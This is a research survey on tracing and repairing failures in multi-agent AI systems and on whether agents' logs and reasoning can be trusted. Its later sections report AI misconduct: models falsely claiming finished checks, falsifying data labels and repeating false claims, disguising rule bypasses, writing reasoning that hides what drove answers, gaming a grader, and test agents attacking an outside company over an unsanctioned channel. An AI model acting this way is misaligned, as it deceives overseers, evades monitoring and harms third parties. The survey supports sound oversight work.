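where β is a positive constant. If the earlier model gave a fragment a probability of 8% and the trained model gives it 2%, the ratio is 0.25 and the score is negative. Under idealised assumptions, the score measures how much better the action is than the trained model's average action in that situation. Oh and colleagues combine the scores within each step and name the step with the lowest result.

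The method's reported accuracy on the long Who&When runs is close to AgenTracer's, without any training for attribution. It needs exact probabilities from both versions of a model, so it is practical mainly for models with open weights, but it can score steps written by a different model.

### Recent models and simple prompts

Many of these methods were developed to compensate for models that could barely do the task. More recent models do much better with a simple prompt. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five of them on part of Who&When:

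| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The best of these scores about match those of EMFA with GPT-4o. For comparison, GPT-5 named the right step in 27.8% of the short runs and 13.8% of the long ones when Wang and colleagues showed it each run one step at a time.

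Judging from the percentages, Zheng and colleagues used only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. Opus 4.8 found 11 of the 28 decisive steps in the long runs, but with so few runs, its true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 58%. The ranking of the five models is therefore weak evidence of which ones are better at finding the step. Who&When has also been public since 2025, so some of its labels may have been in the newer models' training data.

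Zheng and colleagues describe the commercial models' advantage on the long runs as modest, and conclude that making models larger won't be enough. The advantage looks bigger than that in their table. With the same kind of prompt, the commercial models found between seven and 11 of the 28 faulty steps, while the small open models, with up to 7 billion parameters, found at most three.

### How does a model pick a step?

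The main part of the study uses the activations of seven small open models, which are the long lists of numbers a model produces for each word fragment as it processes a log. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise the faulty step from the activations at the end of every step. On the short runs, the probes identified the right step in 37% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. With the best of three prompts, the same models identified it in 11% to 24% of cases.

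Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, meaning that the model has enough information to identify the faulty step but names another one. But the probes learned from logs with the faulty step marked, while the prompted models received no such training. A probe could therefore learn what faulty steps tend to look like in these two systems, even if the model never uses that information. Zheng and colleagues also trained probes at many points in each model and don't say how they chose which result to report.

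A second experiment gives better evidence that the models use some of this information. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine which earlier text influences the next word. Using labelled examples, Zheng and colleagues identified heads that concentrated on the faulty step just before the model answered. They found other heads that strongly influenced which step number the model wrote. In a procedure they call grafting, the program chooses a step by a vote among the first group of heads, then adjusts the second group to favour that step's number.

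Grafting raised step accuracy on the short runs to between 22% and 38%, and it beat the best prompt for every model. Qwen 7B's accuracy, for example, rose from 14.3% to 30.2%. These models apparently directed some attention to the faulty step but often failed to name it. The researchers still needed labelled failures to choose the heads, and they didn't test whether the larger commercial models have the same problem.

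This means that the step a small model names as faulty may not reliably show what it has detected. Developers can use probes or grafting only when they have access to a model's internals.

### Finding every error

A developer may want to find every error in a run, including those that did not decide its outcome. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built for this purpose from 148 runs of research and programming agents. Four annotators with experience in software and log analysis marked 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per run. The logs use a version of the OpenTelemetry format, and each error has a location, a category, a short piece of evidence and an impact rating.

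TRAIL's error categories cover reasoning, planning and coordination, and technical faults. In one low-impact error, an agent tried to print the first 20 entries in a list of files but printed the first 20 characters. In a high-impact error, an agent said it would call a search agent, but its code only printed the request. A model tested on TRAIL has to find both errors, whereas an attribution method would ideally ignore the first and might identify the second.

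The best model in the original tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11% on a joint measure that requires both the right location and the right category. The other models tested included OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three date from the first half of 2025, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. The logs were also very long, and some were longer than a model could take in at once.

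TRAIL's 11% isn't comparable to the 30% on TraceElephant because the tasks and scoring differ. A full list of errors helps developers find weaknesses that recur across many runs, even if they did no harm in a particular run. It is less useful for deciding what to repair first, because many runs succeed despite a mistake and developers still have to work out which errors mattered.

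## Does finding the faulty step lead to a repair?

A developer who has found the faulty step can repair both the failed run, by having the agent resume from just before the mistake, and whatever caused the mistake, such as a prompt, a tool or the harness. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) makes the same distinction between correcting an ongoing run and making sure the agent doesn't repeat the mistake. In the invoice example, resuming at step 3 with the rate of 1.10 corrects the run, while updating the rate file or replacing it with a live rate service helps prevent the same error in later invoices.

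Knowing which step was faulty makes it easier to rescue a single run, but more than half of the restarted agent runs in the main published test still failed. There is less evidence on lasting repairs, because some studies fix the cause without checking whether the agent then fails less often.

### Correcting a mistake at a known step

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear evidence that knowing where an error is matters for correcting it. They tested finding and correcting errors separately, using 2,186 step-by-step answers that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle. For four of the five kinds, at least three people marked the first wrong step in each answer, and they almost always agreed. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, identified the first wrong step or correctly reported no mistake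 in only 52.9% of cases.

To test correction, a program kept the steps before the first mistake and had PaLM 2 rewrite the mistaken step, with some randomness, until it differed from the original. The model then finished the answer. It received no explanation of what had been wrong. As a control, the program did the same from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true step | Wrong answers fixed, random step | Right answers broken, true step | Right answers broken, random step |
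|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

(Right answers can break because some of them contain a mistake that happened not to matter.)

Finding the faulty step helps with repair, but most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the correct step identified. In four of the tasks, restarting from the faulty step fixed 1.7 to 2.2 times as many answers as restarting from a random step. In the bracket task it fixed 3.5 times as many, probably because those answers averaged 24.5 steps and a random pick rarely landed on the mistake.

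The break rates are rough, since most tasks had only 45 right answers, but they still matter a great deal for an accurate model. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the object-tracking task, the method would raise a model with 50% accuracy to 68.6% but lower one with 99% accuracy to 92.8%.

They also simulated less reliable locators. On most tasks, the fix rate exceeded the break rate once the locator was right about 60% to 70% of the time. A model that gets half its answers right would break even at that point, and a more accurate model would need a better locator. A small classifier they trained on the other four tasks found the right step in only 6% to 38% of cases. The best methods for agents' logs find it in a third to a half of cases, which would also be too low, though a threshold from word puzzles may not apply to agents.

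PaLM 2 is now an old model, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on current models. Rewriting a line of reasoning also has no side effects, whereas an agent may already have changed files or sent messages by the time anyone finds the mistake.

### Restarting an agent from a saved state

For an agent, the equivalent experiment needs checkpoints, which are saved copies of everything required to resume a run. It has four steps:

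1. The harness saves a checkpoint after every step, with the conversation so far, the agent's instructions, the model settings and the state of any files or web pages.
2. The developer restores the checkpoint from just before the suspect step.
3. The developer changes one thing, such as the instruction for that step, and leaves the rest alone.
4. The agent runs on to the end, and the developer compares the result with the original.

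If the agent in the invoice run has already written 1,302 dollars in the ledger, the harness has to restore the ledger as well as the conversation. Otherwise, the restarted agent might add a second entry, or read the first and copy it. The harness should also redirect outgoing emails to a test account.

One successful restart is weak evidence that an edit fixed the error, because a model may answer differently each time. Suppose a run would succeed 30% of the time if the agent resumed from the checkpoint with no change. A useless edit would also appear to work 30% of the time. With three attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Requiring two successes out of three lowers the chance of a false conclusion to about 22%, which is still high.

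The developer therefore needs a control, a set of reruns from the same checkpoint without the edit. If the edit raises the success rate from 30% to 60%, the developer needs about 42 runs with the edit and 42 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is too many for one invoice but feasible for a test that pools many failed cases.

### How many failed runs does a targeted change rescue?

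*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated the restart procedure. The tool splits a failed run wherever the agents made a new plan and treats each part as a separate attempt. For each attempt, GPT-4o names a suspect step and writes a replacement instruction or plan. The tool then restores the checkpoint, makes the change and runs the agents three times. The published Who&When logs contained too little information to restore a run, so Ma and colleagues reran those tasks with checkpoints.

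The experiments used Magentic-One for research tasks from the AssistantBench and GAIA benchmarks, and a second system for school mathematics. An edit counts as validated if at least two of its three runs succeed. It counts as inconclusive if, for example, the agents never carry out the new instruction.

| Tasks | Failed cases | Attempts edited | Runs that succeeded | Edits validated | Edits inconclusive |
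|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 26 | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 26 | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 26 | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 28.6% |
| School mathematics | 214 | 198 | 49.0% | not reported | not reported |

The success rates are percentages of restarted runs, not of failed cases. A case with four edited attempts had 12 chances to succeed, so the share of cases with at least one success could be higher than 17.6%. But the 49.0% excludes 73 of the 214 failed mathematics cases because the tool produced no edit for them.

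The model that wrote the edits could also see the correct answer, so some edits may have worked by steering the agents towards it.

Ma and colleagues compared their tool with two forms of self-criticism on the 26 mixed-difficulty GAIA cases. In one, the model criticised and rewrote the final answer, and in the other, the agents received the criticism and worked for one more round. Neither rescued any of the cases. Both left the failed run in place and added to its end, so the comparison supports going back to an earlier point in the run. It doesn't show that the edit or the choice of step mattered. Testing that would require plain reruns from the same checkpoints and edits at random steps.

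Ma and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how often failed tasks succeed when simply rerun from the beginning. The 57 AssistantBench and mixed-difficulty GAIA tasks came from Who&When, which contains only failed runs. When the team reran these tasks to collect checkpoints, five succeeded, or 9%. With so few tasks, the true rate could be from about 4% to 19%. Edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time. Editing is probably better than plain repetition, especially as the 52 tasks that failed again are likely to be the harder ones, but the evidence is weak.

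*Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method, AgentDebug, which sorts errors by whether they arise in memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. It reportedly improved task success by up to 26%. That figure is a best case and doesn't directly give the share of failed runs rescued. For an agent that starts at 40%, a 26% improvement could mean a rise to about 50% if the gain is relative, or to 66% if it is in percentage points, which would rescue 17% or 43% of its failures. *AgentDebugX* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues) describes the team's later toolkit, which adds the rerun to the procedure so that a developer can see whether the proposed recovery works.

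### The right step and the wrong repair

A correctly located fault may go unrepaired, and a wrong attribution may still prompt a useful change, as Tyen and colleagues showed with random restarts. Suppose a developer blames the ledger entry in step 4, when the fault is actually in step 2, and tells the agent to write the rate's date beside every converted amount. The agent now has to look at the date and may notice that the rate is old.

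Ma and colleagues found that any of several edits could make the same failed run succeed. They also reviewed 29 of the expert labels in Who&When and judged 14 uncertain, including seven where they saw no clear error at the labelled step. An attribution method that disagrees with such a label may still lead to a good repair. When they added explicit step numbers to the logs, GPT-4o's accuracy in naming the faulty step rose from 15% to 40% on the short runs and from 6% to 21% on the long ones.

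Testing an edit can also expose a false diagnosis. In one GAIA task, the agents had to find the scheduled arrival time of a Florida train. The tool's diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, and its edit instructed the agent to open the file. The agent had already opened the file. When it followed the instruction, the run failed again, so Ma and colleagues rejected the diagnosis.

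In other cases the agents could not follow the new instruction. The tool instructed a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, where the link it needed was, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. It also couldn't read PDF files properly. Rewording the instruction would not have fixed either problem. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and changed the PDF handling, the same kind of edit solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

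Knowing which step failed therefore isn't enough to choose a repair. *ProbeAgent* (2026) points out that failures that look alike can need different corrections. For example, a file may be missing because a write failed or for some other reason. It can help to test the model on the failed operation by itself. *Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed runs, describes failures in which the model could do the operation in isolation. Such failures suggest a problem with the agent's context, which a developer can change without replacing the model. If the bookkeeping agent reliably picks the current rate from a short list but not from a long prompt, the harness should give it the short list.

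### Finding defects in the prompts

A developer can also check an agent's instructions for causes of failure before any run fails. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, did this for a working system of seven Claude agents that handle software tickets in the tracking program Jira. Their instructions filled eight files and about 7,150 lines. In each round, one or more Claude agents checked the files against a seven-point checklist and reported their findings with line numbers. Calboreanu then corrected the files and searched the text to confirm each correction.

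Nine successive rounds found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects, for a total of 51. Twelve were outdated references to Jira, many left over from a change that stopped one agent from creating tickets. Five were mismatches in the data that one agent passes to another. In the most serious mismatch, one agent wrote a field named "priority_score" and the next expected "fix_priority", so the second agent could have sorted an empty list without reporting an error.

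That mismatch surfaced only in round 8. In the first two rounds, the auditor read one file at a time, so it couldn't find disagreements between files. From round 6 it read all eight files together. The counts therefore reflect changes in how the auditor searched as well as the falling number of defects, and they don't show how many rounds another system would need.

Some corrections also caused new defects. In round 5, Calboreanu removed a setting from one file, which made an entry in the change history wrong, an error found in round 6. For this reason, and because a model may miss something on any one pass, he recommends stopping only after two clean rounds in a row, although his own audit stopped after one.

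Claude audited instructions it had written itself, so it might have missed its own habitual errors. As a partial check, Calboreanu planted five defects in a small artificial set of instructions and had models from four companies audit it three times each. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found all five every time. Claude Opus 4.8 missed one defect in one run, and Grok 4.3 missed the same outdated reference in all three.

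The audit made the instructions more consistent, but the study did not measure whether the agents worked better afterwards. None of the 51 defects is tied to a particular failed run, and some may never have caused one.

### Repairing a design with exact counterexamples

For one class of errors, a program can supply the exact sequence of events that leads to failure. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that work at the same time and share resources. Such agents can deadlock, with each waiting for another and none able to continue.

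On their laboratory's website, Xia and colleagues describe an example in which a developer agent reserves the code repository and then asks for the build server, while a testing agent reserves the build server and then asks for the repository. If each makes its first reservation before the other makes its second, both wait forever. Otherwise, one agent finishes and the other can then proceed. A team could watch many successful runs without seeing the order of events that causes the failure.

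In TraceFix, Claude Opus 4.6 lists the agents, shared resources and message channels, then writes each agent's sequence of reservations and messages in a formal language. A model checker, a program that explores every possible order of events, looks for an order that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns that order, and Claude revises the design. The checker then examines the whole design again, which also catches any new violation the revision introduced. In the example, the repair has each agent reserve only one of the two resources.

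Xia and colleagues tested 48 coordination tasks. The first design passed in 30, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repairs. In another example from the website, a reviewing agent stopped after three approvals, even though developers might return with revised work. The repaired version waits until every developer reports being finished.

Unlike the prompt audit, this study also tested how agents behaved afterwards. On 15 tasks, agents worked from either a design that had passed the checker or one that had not, with everything else the same. They got stuck in 31.1% of runs with unverified designs (about 42 of 135) and 14.1% of runs with verified ones (about 19 of 135). The average share of task objectives completed rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. This is good evidence that the whole procedure leads to a lasting repair. It doesn't isolate the value of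 the exact counterexample, because no comparison group revised its designs the same number of times without one.

A clean result holds only within the checker's limits, which include a fixed number of agents and normally at most three waiting messages per channel. The checker also checks only what the formal description contains. It could show that two bookkeeping agents never block each other's access to the ledger, but it would not detect an outdated exchange rate, because the description does not include exchange rates.

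Agents may also depart from the verified design. Each agent's prompt includes its verified sequence of steps, and a monitor blocks messages and reservations that the design doesn't list, but nothing forces the agent to take the steps in order. Across all 48 tasks, 8.8% of runs with this monitor still got stuck. Stricter control lowered that to 4.5%, but it also lowered the share of runs that met every objective from 81.5% to 44.7%, because the agents could no longer adapt when a tool failed.

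The repairs can also weaken the design. Five of the 29 repairs came after the checker timed out because it had too many possibilities to explore. Some of these simplified how the agents retry a failed operation, so the new design passed partly because it described less of the original task. On tasks with such timeouts, the verified designs had mixed results.

### Do lessons from failures help on new tasks?

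Most agent failures have no formal counterexample, so developers have to draw more general lessons from traces. Programs that search for better prompts or workflows usually receive a score or a free-text criticism of each run. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) proposes giving these programs named categories of failure instead. The method derives the categories from traces once, people check them, and later runs reuse them. Unlike a score of zero, which shows only that a run failed, a category such as "used outdated data" suggests what to change and lets developers count how often the problem recurs.

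A change that prevents one failure can cause others. Suppose the developer responds to the wrong ledger entry by adding "always use today's exchange rate" to the prompt. The agent will get that invoice right, but it will get others wrong if the company's rules require the rate from the date of the invoice. Rerunning the failed case won't reveal the new errors, so the developer also has to run cases that used to succeed and new ones that weren't used to write the instruction.

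*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of problem with stored lessons. The agent performed worse with the full collection in its context, because a lesson about one failure can mislead the agent when that failure hasn't occurred. The paper's system keeps the collection outside the context and retrieves only the matching lessons to guide recovery when it detects a failure, such as an invalid tool call or a repeated action.

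Ji and colleagues report that the lessons also helped on tasks they were not drawn from, as a lasting repair must. The system adds a lesson only if it judges, without access to the task's score, that the agent has recovered. It could therefore store a lesson from a recovery that only looked successful, for example if the bookkeeping agent stopped repeating its rate lookup and settled on 1.05.

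## Can an agent's record of its own work be trusted?

The reliability of an entry in an agent's log depends mainly on whether the harness or the model wrote it. The harness records the text the model received, the tools it called and the results they returned. The model writes its reasons, its confidence and statements such as "tests passed". A log can store both kinds of entry in the same format with the same kind of identifier, so a reader can easily mistake the model's claim for something the harness recorded.

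Suppose the bookkeeping agent ends its report on the invoice with "I checked the rate with the bank (see E3)". The log might contain these entries:

| Entry | Written by | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lookup returned 1.05 | Harness | The tool returned this number | The number may be out of date |
| "I used 1.05 because it is today's rate" | Model | The model wrote this explanation | Both the date and the reason |
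| "I checked the rate with the bank" | Model | The model made this claim | The agent may never have contacted the bank |
| E3, cited as evidence | Harness stores it, model cites it | An entry named E3 exists | E3 may be a second copy of the old rate file |

A program can confirm that E3 exists, but someone still has to open it and compare it with the claim. If the harness logs every tool call and the log shows no call to the bank, the claim is false. The claim may still be false if the log does show a call, because the agent could have asked for the rate for 3 March.

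### False reports of finished work

Agents sometimes claim to have run checks that they never ran. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's most capable broadly released model, describes two tests for this kind of false reporting. The first used coding tasks selected to elicit false claims about completed actions, verification or work still running in the background. With both models set to reason for as long as possible, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In the second test, the model received a question that needed a web search but had no working search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

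These ratios show progress but not how common the problem is. A fourfold difference could mean rates of 40% and 10%, or 4% and 1%. The tests also left out the standard instructions that OpenAI uses in its own products to discourage such deception, so neither model's rate would apply to ordinary use.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, reported to OpenAI on a simulated research project in which models had to label data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction, so a company that ran many such jobs could not rely on Astra to point out the data sets it had corrupted.

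Apollo doesn't consider the low rate strong evidence of honesty. In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

The harness can prevent some false reports by writing the relevant fields itself. It can record which tests ran, at which step, on which version of the code and with what result, instead of accepting "tests passed" from the model. The version matters because an agent may pass the tests at step 40 and change the code at step 45, after which "tests passed" is true only of the earlier version.

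### Does written reasoning show what produced the answer?

A harness can't record why a model chose a rate, so an investigator may read the reasoning the model wrote before it acted. That reasoning can be well supported but unfaithful, meaning it doesn't describe what actually produced the answer. The agent might justify a rate by the date on the file when it had simply taken the first number in the list.

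Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' reasoning in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, but at rates this low, the absence of a mention is weak evidence that the hint had no influence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that an agent relied on an old email, and that agents mention relying on an email 25% of the time when they did and never when they didn't. Finding no mention of the email lowers the estimate only to 24%. If agents mentioned it 90% of the time when they relied on it, finding no mention would lower the estimate to about 4%.

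OpenAI now runs similar tests on its models. In one type, the experimenters change something in the model's input, such as adding a hint, and a second model, called the monitor, has to tell whether the change influenced the answer. In other types, the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took, or predict a property of its output, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it clears:

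score = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

The score measures what OpenAI calls monitorability, which is how much information a monitor can get from the text. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it catches every real case but also flags every harmless one.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview attributes the findings largely to tests in which experimenters told the model to evade the monitor. But according to the system card, monitors that read only Astra's reasoning also did worse when nobody had asked the model to hide anything.

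Most of that drop came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short or empty, and in several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer reasoning texts of equal length. But in a set of health questions, Astra remained harder to monitor when it wrote at length. Adding a patient's opinion to the input shifted its answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that opinion. Astra acknowledged the opinion's influence in its final answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so investigators shouldn't assume that private reasoning always discloses more than the final answer.

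An agent's wording can also hide a fault, even when its record omits nothing. On coding tasks that the model could complete only by breaking a rule, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to state openly that it was bypassing the constraint. Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI doesn't treat this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a reviewer who searches a log for words such as "bypass" would miss workarounds described this way.

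Astra is also much better at following instructions about what its reasoning should look like. When the reasoning ran to roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. A log of that run would contain a complete reasoning text unrelated to the answer.

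### When the reasoning is still good evidence

The argument for keeping and reading a model's reasoning depends on tasks that the model cannot do without writing it out. A person who needs paper to multiply two large numbers will leave the intermediate results on the page. Likewise, if a model has to write out its steps to reach an answer, the steps that matter should be in the text. The mug example doesn't contradict this, because Astra could recall the single fact it needed without reasoning.

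When a task required written reasoning, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide that reasoning by encoding it in unrelated text. Across the tests that didn't instruct the model to hide anything, monitors that could read its reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and answers. Reading the reasoning therefore usually helps with debugging.

But models need written reasoning for fewer and fewer tasks. The system card cites a suggestion from the UK's AI Security Institute that the length of task a model can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold with Astra. A strong model can convert 1,240 euros at a rate of 1.05 without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may not show the bookkeeping error. A long investigation of a software fault would probably leave more of a written record.

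Changes in model design may further reduce how much of a model's reasoning people can read. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation before the model writes a word. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning text, but is still investigating the cause.

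An agent's written reasoning is most useful to a developer as a lead to test. If the agent wrote "the rate is from March, but it will do", the developer knows which input to change when replaying the step. The replay is still necessary even if the agent wrote nothing about the date.

### Confessions

Another approach is to ask the model afterwards what it did wrong, and to train it so that admitting a fault costs it nothing. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a trial of this idea with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model has answered, a system message asks for a separate report, the confession, with three parts:

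- every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have satisfied
- an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each one
- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls

During training, a separate model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. That score affects only the confession. What the model confesses doesn't change the score for its main answer, so a model that cheated on a test can keep whatever reward the cheating earned and receive more for admitting it. If admissions lowered the main reward, the model would learn to stop making them.

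In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't get the counts right, but it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which made the letter look correct to a careless grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the word counts.

OpenAI gives a false-negative rate of 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This is the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it. It isn't the share of violations that went unconfessed, which also depends on how often the model misbehaved:

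share of violations missed = (probability of a violation with no confession) / (probability of a violation)

The model failed to confess about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of the cases, or 22% if it broke them in 20% of cases. The average covers several tests, so the share it failed to confess could vary widely between them.

The scoring model has no ground truth on whether the answer complied, because a developer who had it could penalise the violation directly. It scores only how complete and well evidenced the confession is. The method therefore assumes that a truthful confession is easier for a model to produce than a consistent false one that the scoring model would accept.

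An experiment supports this assumption. OpenAI trained both the model's answers and its confessions against a judge that was easy to fool. As training went on, the answers scored higher with that judge but lower with a stronger evaluator. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its violations. The experiment used little computing power and data, and OpenAI presents it as a proof of concept.

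Like other self-checks, a confession misses mistakes that the model hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that almost all the violations that confessions missed came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or an error the model was unaware of. Confessions should be more useful for skipped checks and shortcuts the agent took knowingly, which it may hide in its main report. Another limitation is that the published method asks the model about its last answer, but an agent may have made its mistake dozens of steps earlier.

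*Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that confession training changes the same weights the model uses for its normal work, so it could in theory make that work worse. The paper instead puts the honest persona in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model does the task and on when it reports, so training the persona can't change the model's main answers. However, the adapter doesn't give the persona any information that the model lacked. OpenAI's Astra system card lists confessions as one way to keep models monitorable if their written reasoning becomes less informative.

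### Logs that reveal tampering

Even an accurate record is of little use if somebody can change it unnoticed. A tamper-evident log makes changes visible by linking its entries with hashes, the short codes computed from a text. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *i* = H(hash of entry *i* − 1, content of entry *i*)

H is a function that gives a completely different code, called a hash, if even one character of its input changes. Suppose someone changes the rate in entry 2 from 1.05 to 1.10 to make it look as if the agent had the right information. The hash of entry 2 no longer matches the one stored in entry 3, so a program that recalculates the chain's hashes will find the mismatch.

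A hash chain alone won't expose tampering by someone who can rewrite the whole log, because they can recalculate every later hash. To prevent this, the harness can sign each entry with a secret key kept out of reach of the agent and anyone else who might alter the log. It can also send the latest hash to another organisation to help detect missing entries at the end. If someone deletes the last ten entries, the remaining chain is still valid, and only a copy of the final hash held elsewhere shows that more entries existed.

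None of this makes the entries true, just as committing a log to a public blockchain wouldn't. The chain would preserve an outdated rate of 1.05 or a false "I checked the rate with the bank" unchanged.

*Auditable Agents* (2026), a position paper, treats protection from tampering as one of five properties that an audit needs. It proposes an "Auditability Card" on which developers disclose how their system handles each of them. The example card describes Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and can block calls that break a rule. (It has no connection with the study of failed runs of the same name.)

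| Property | What the developer must disclose | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Which actions the system records | Tool calls with arguments, output, time and the decision to allow or block |
| Lifecycle coverage | Which phases of the work the record covers | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not chains of delegation |
| Policy checkability | Which rules a program can check | Configurable structural rules, with each decision stored beside the call |
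| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible for an action | The agent that acted and its session, but only part of the delegation behind it |
| Evidence integrity | What protects the record from changes | Signed entries linked by hashes |

The median overhead is 8.3 milliseconds per intercepted call, so a run with 200 tool calls would take about 1.7 seconds longer. This is negligible compared with the time a model takes to generate text. The delay is therefore not a good reason to leave a log unprotected, though developers still have to manage the keys and store the records.

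Aegis's gaps matter most when several agents share a task. If one agent asks another to fetch the exchange rate, the record will show which agent called the rate service but may not show who told it to use the old file. The card also includes a question about what happens if the logs are missing, and Aegis has no built-in way to recover.

### Recovering authorship without a log

When text leaves the system that produced it, for example in an email, the log may not go with it. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose hiding a signature of each agent in its choice of words. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Their method gives each agent a secret key and uses it to make some tokens slightly more likely. Someone with the keys can later measure how well each passage fits each agent:

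fit of agent *a* = average, over a window of tokens, of how well each token matches *a*'s key

A single token is almost no evidence of which agent wrote it, but the average over a longer passage is usually highest for the agent that wrote the passage. A program slides a window along the text and looks for the points where the best-fitting agent changes.

With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. (The project page of *Auditable Agents* gives about 95% for the same method, but the results in the paper don't support that figure.) GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which had to guess from the text without keys, stayed below 33%. The hidden signal had no significant effect on accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

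Nian and colleagues also used the Who&When benchmark to test whether recovered authorship helps find the cause of a failure. With the whole-log prompt, a model named the responsible agent in 54.3% of runs. That fell to 4.2% when the researchers removed the agents' names, and recovering authorship raised it to 24.5%. The 4.2% is easy to beat, because a model can hardly name an agent whose name is missing. Picking at random from a list of the agents would score about 24% overall, calculated from the comparison by Liao and colleagues. Recovered names may therefore have done little more than give the model a list to choose from. Accuracy in naming the faulty step rose only from 9.7% to 10.7%.

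The method also requires the agents' cooperation in advance, and heavy rewriting erodes the signal. Nian and colleagues did not study agents that suppress or forge the signal. The method could help a company work out which of its agents wrote a faulty paragraph, but it would be weak evidence in a dispute with someone who had a reason to cheat.

### What METR could and could not learn from the records

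In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This large incident tested how much investigators can learn from agents' records. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

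The researchers worked mainly from two sets of records. The first was more than 70,000 messages and files from an unsanctioned message board, which the agents used to communicate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and raw reasoning of a single agent run. The researchers relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that had written and read them, which is the kind of link a traceability anchor provides.

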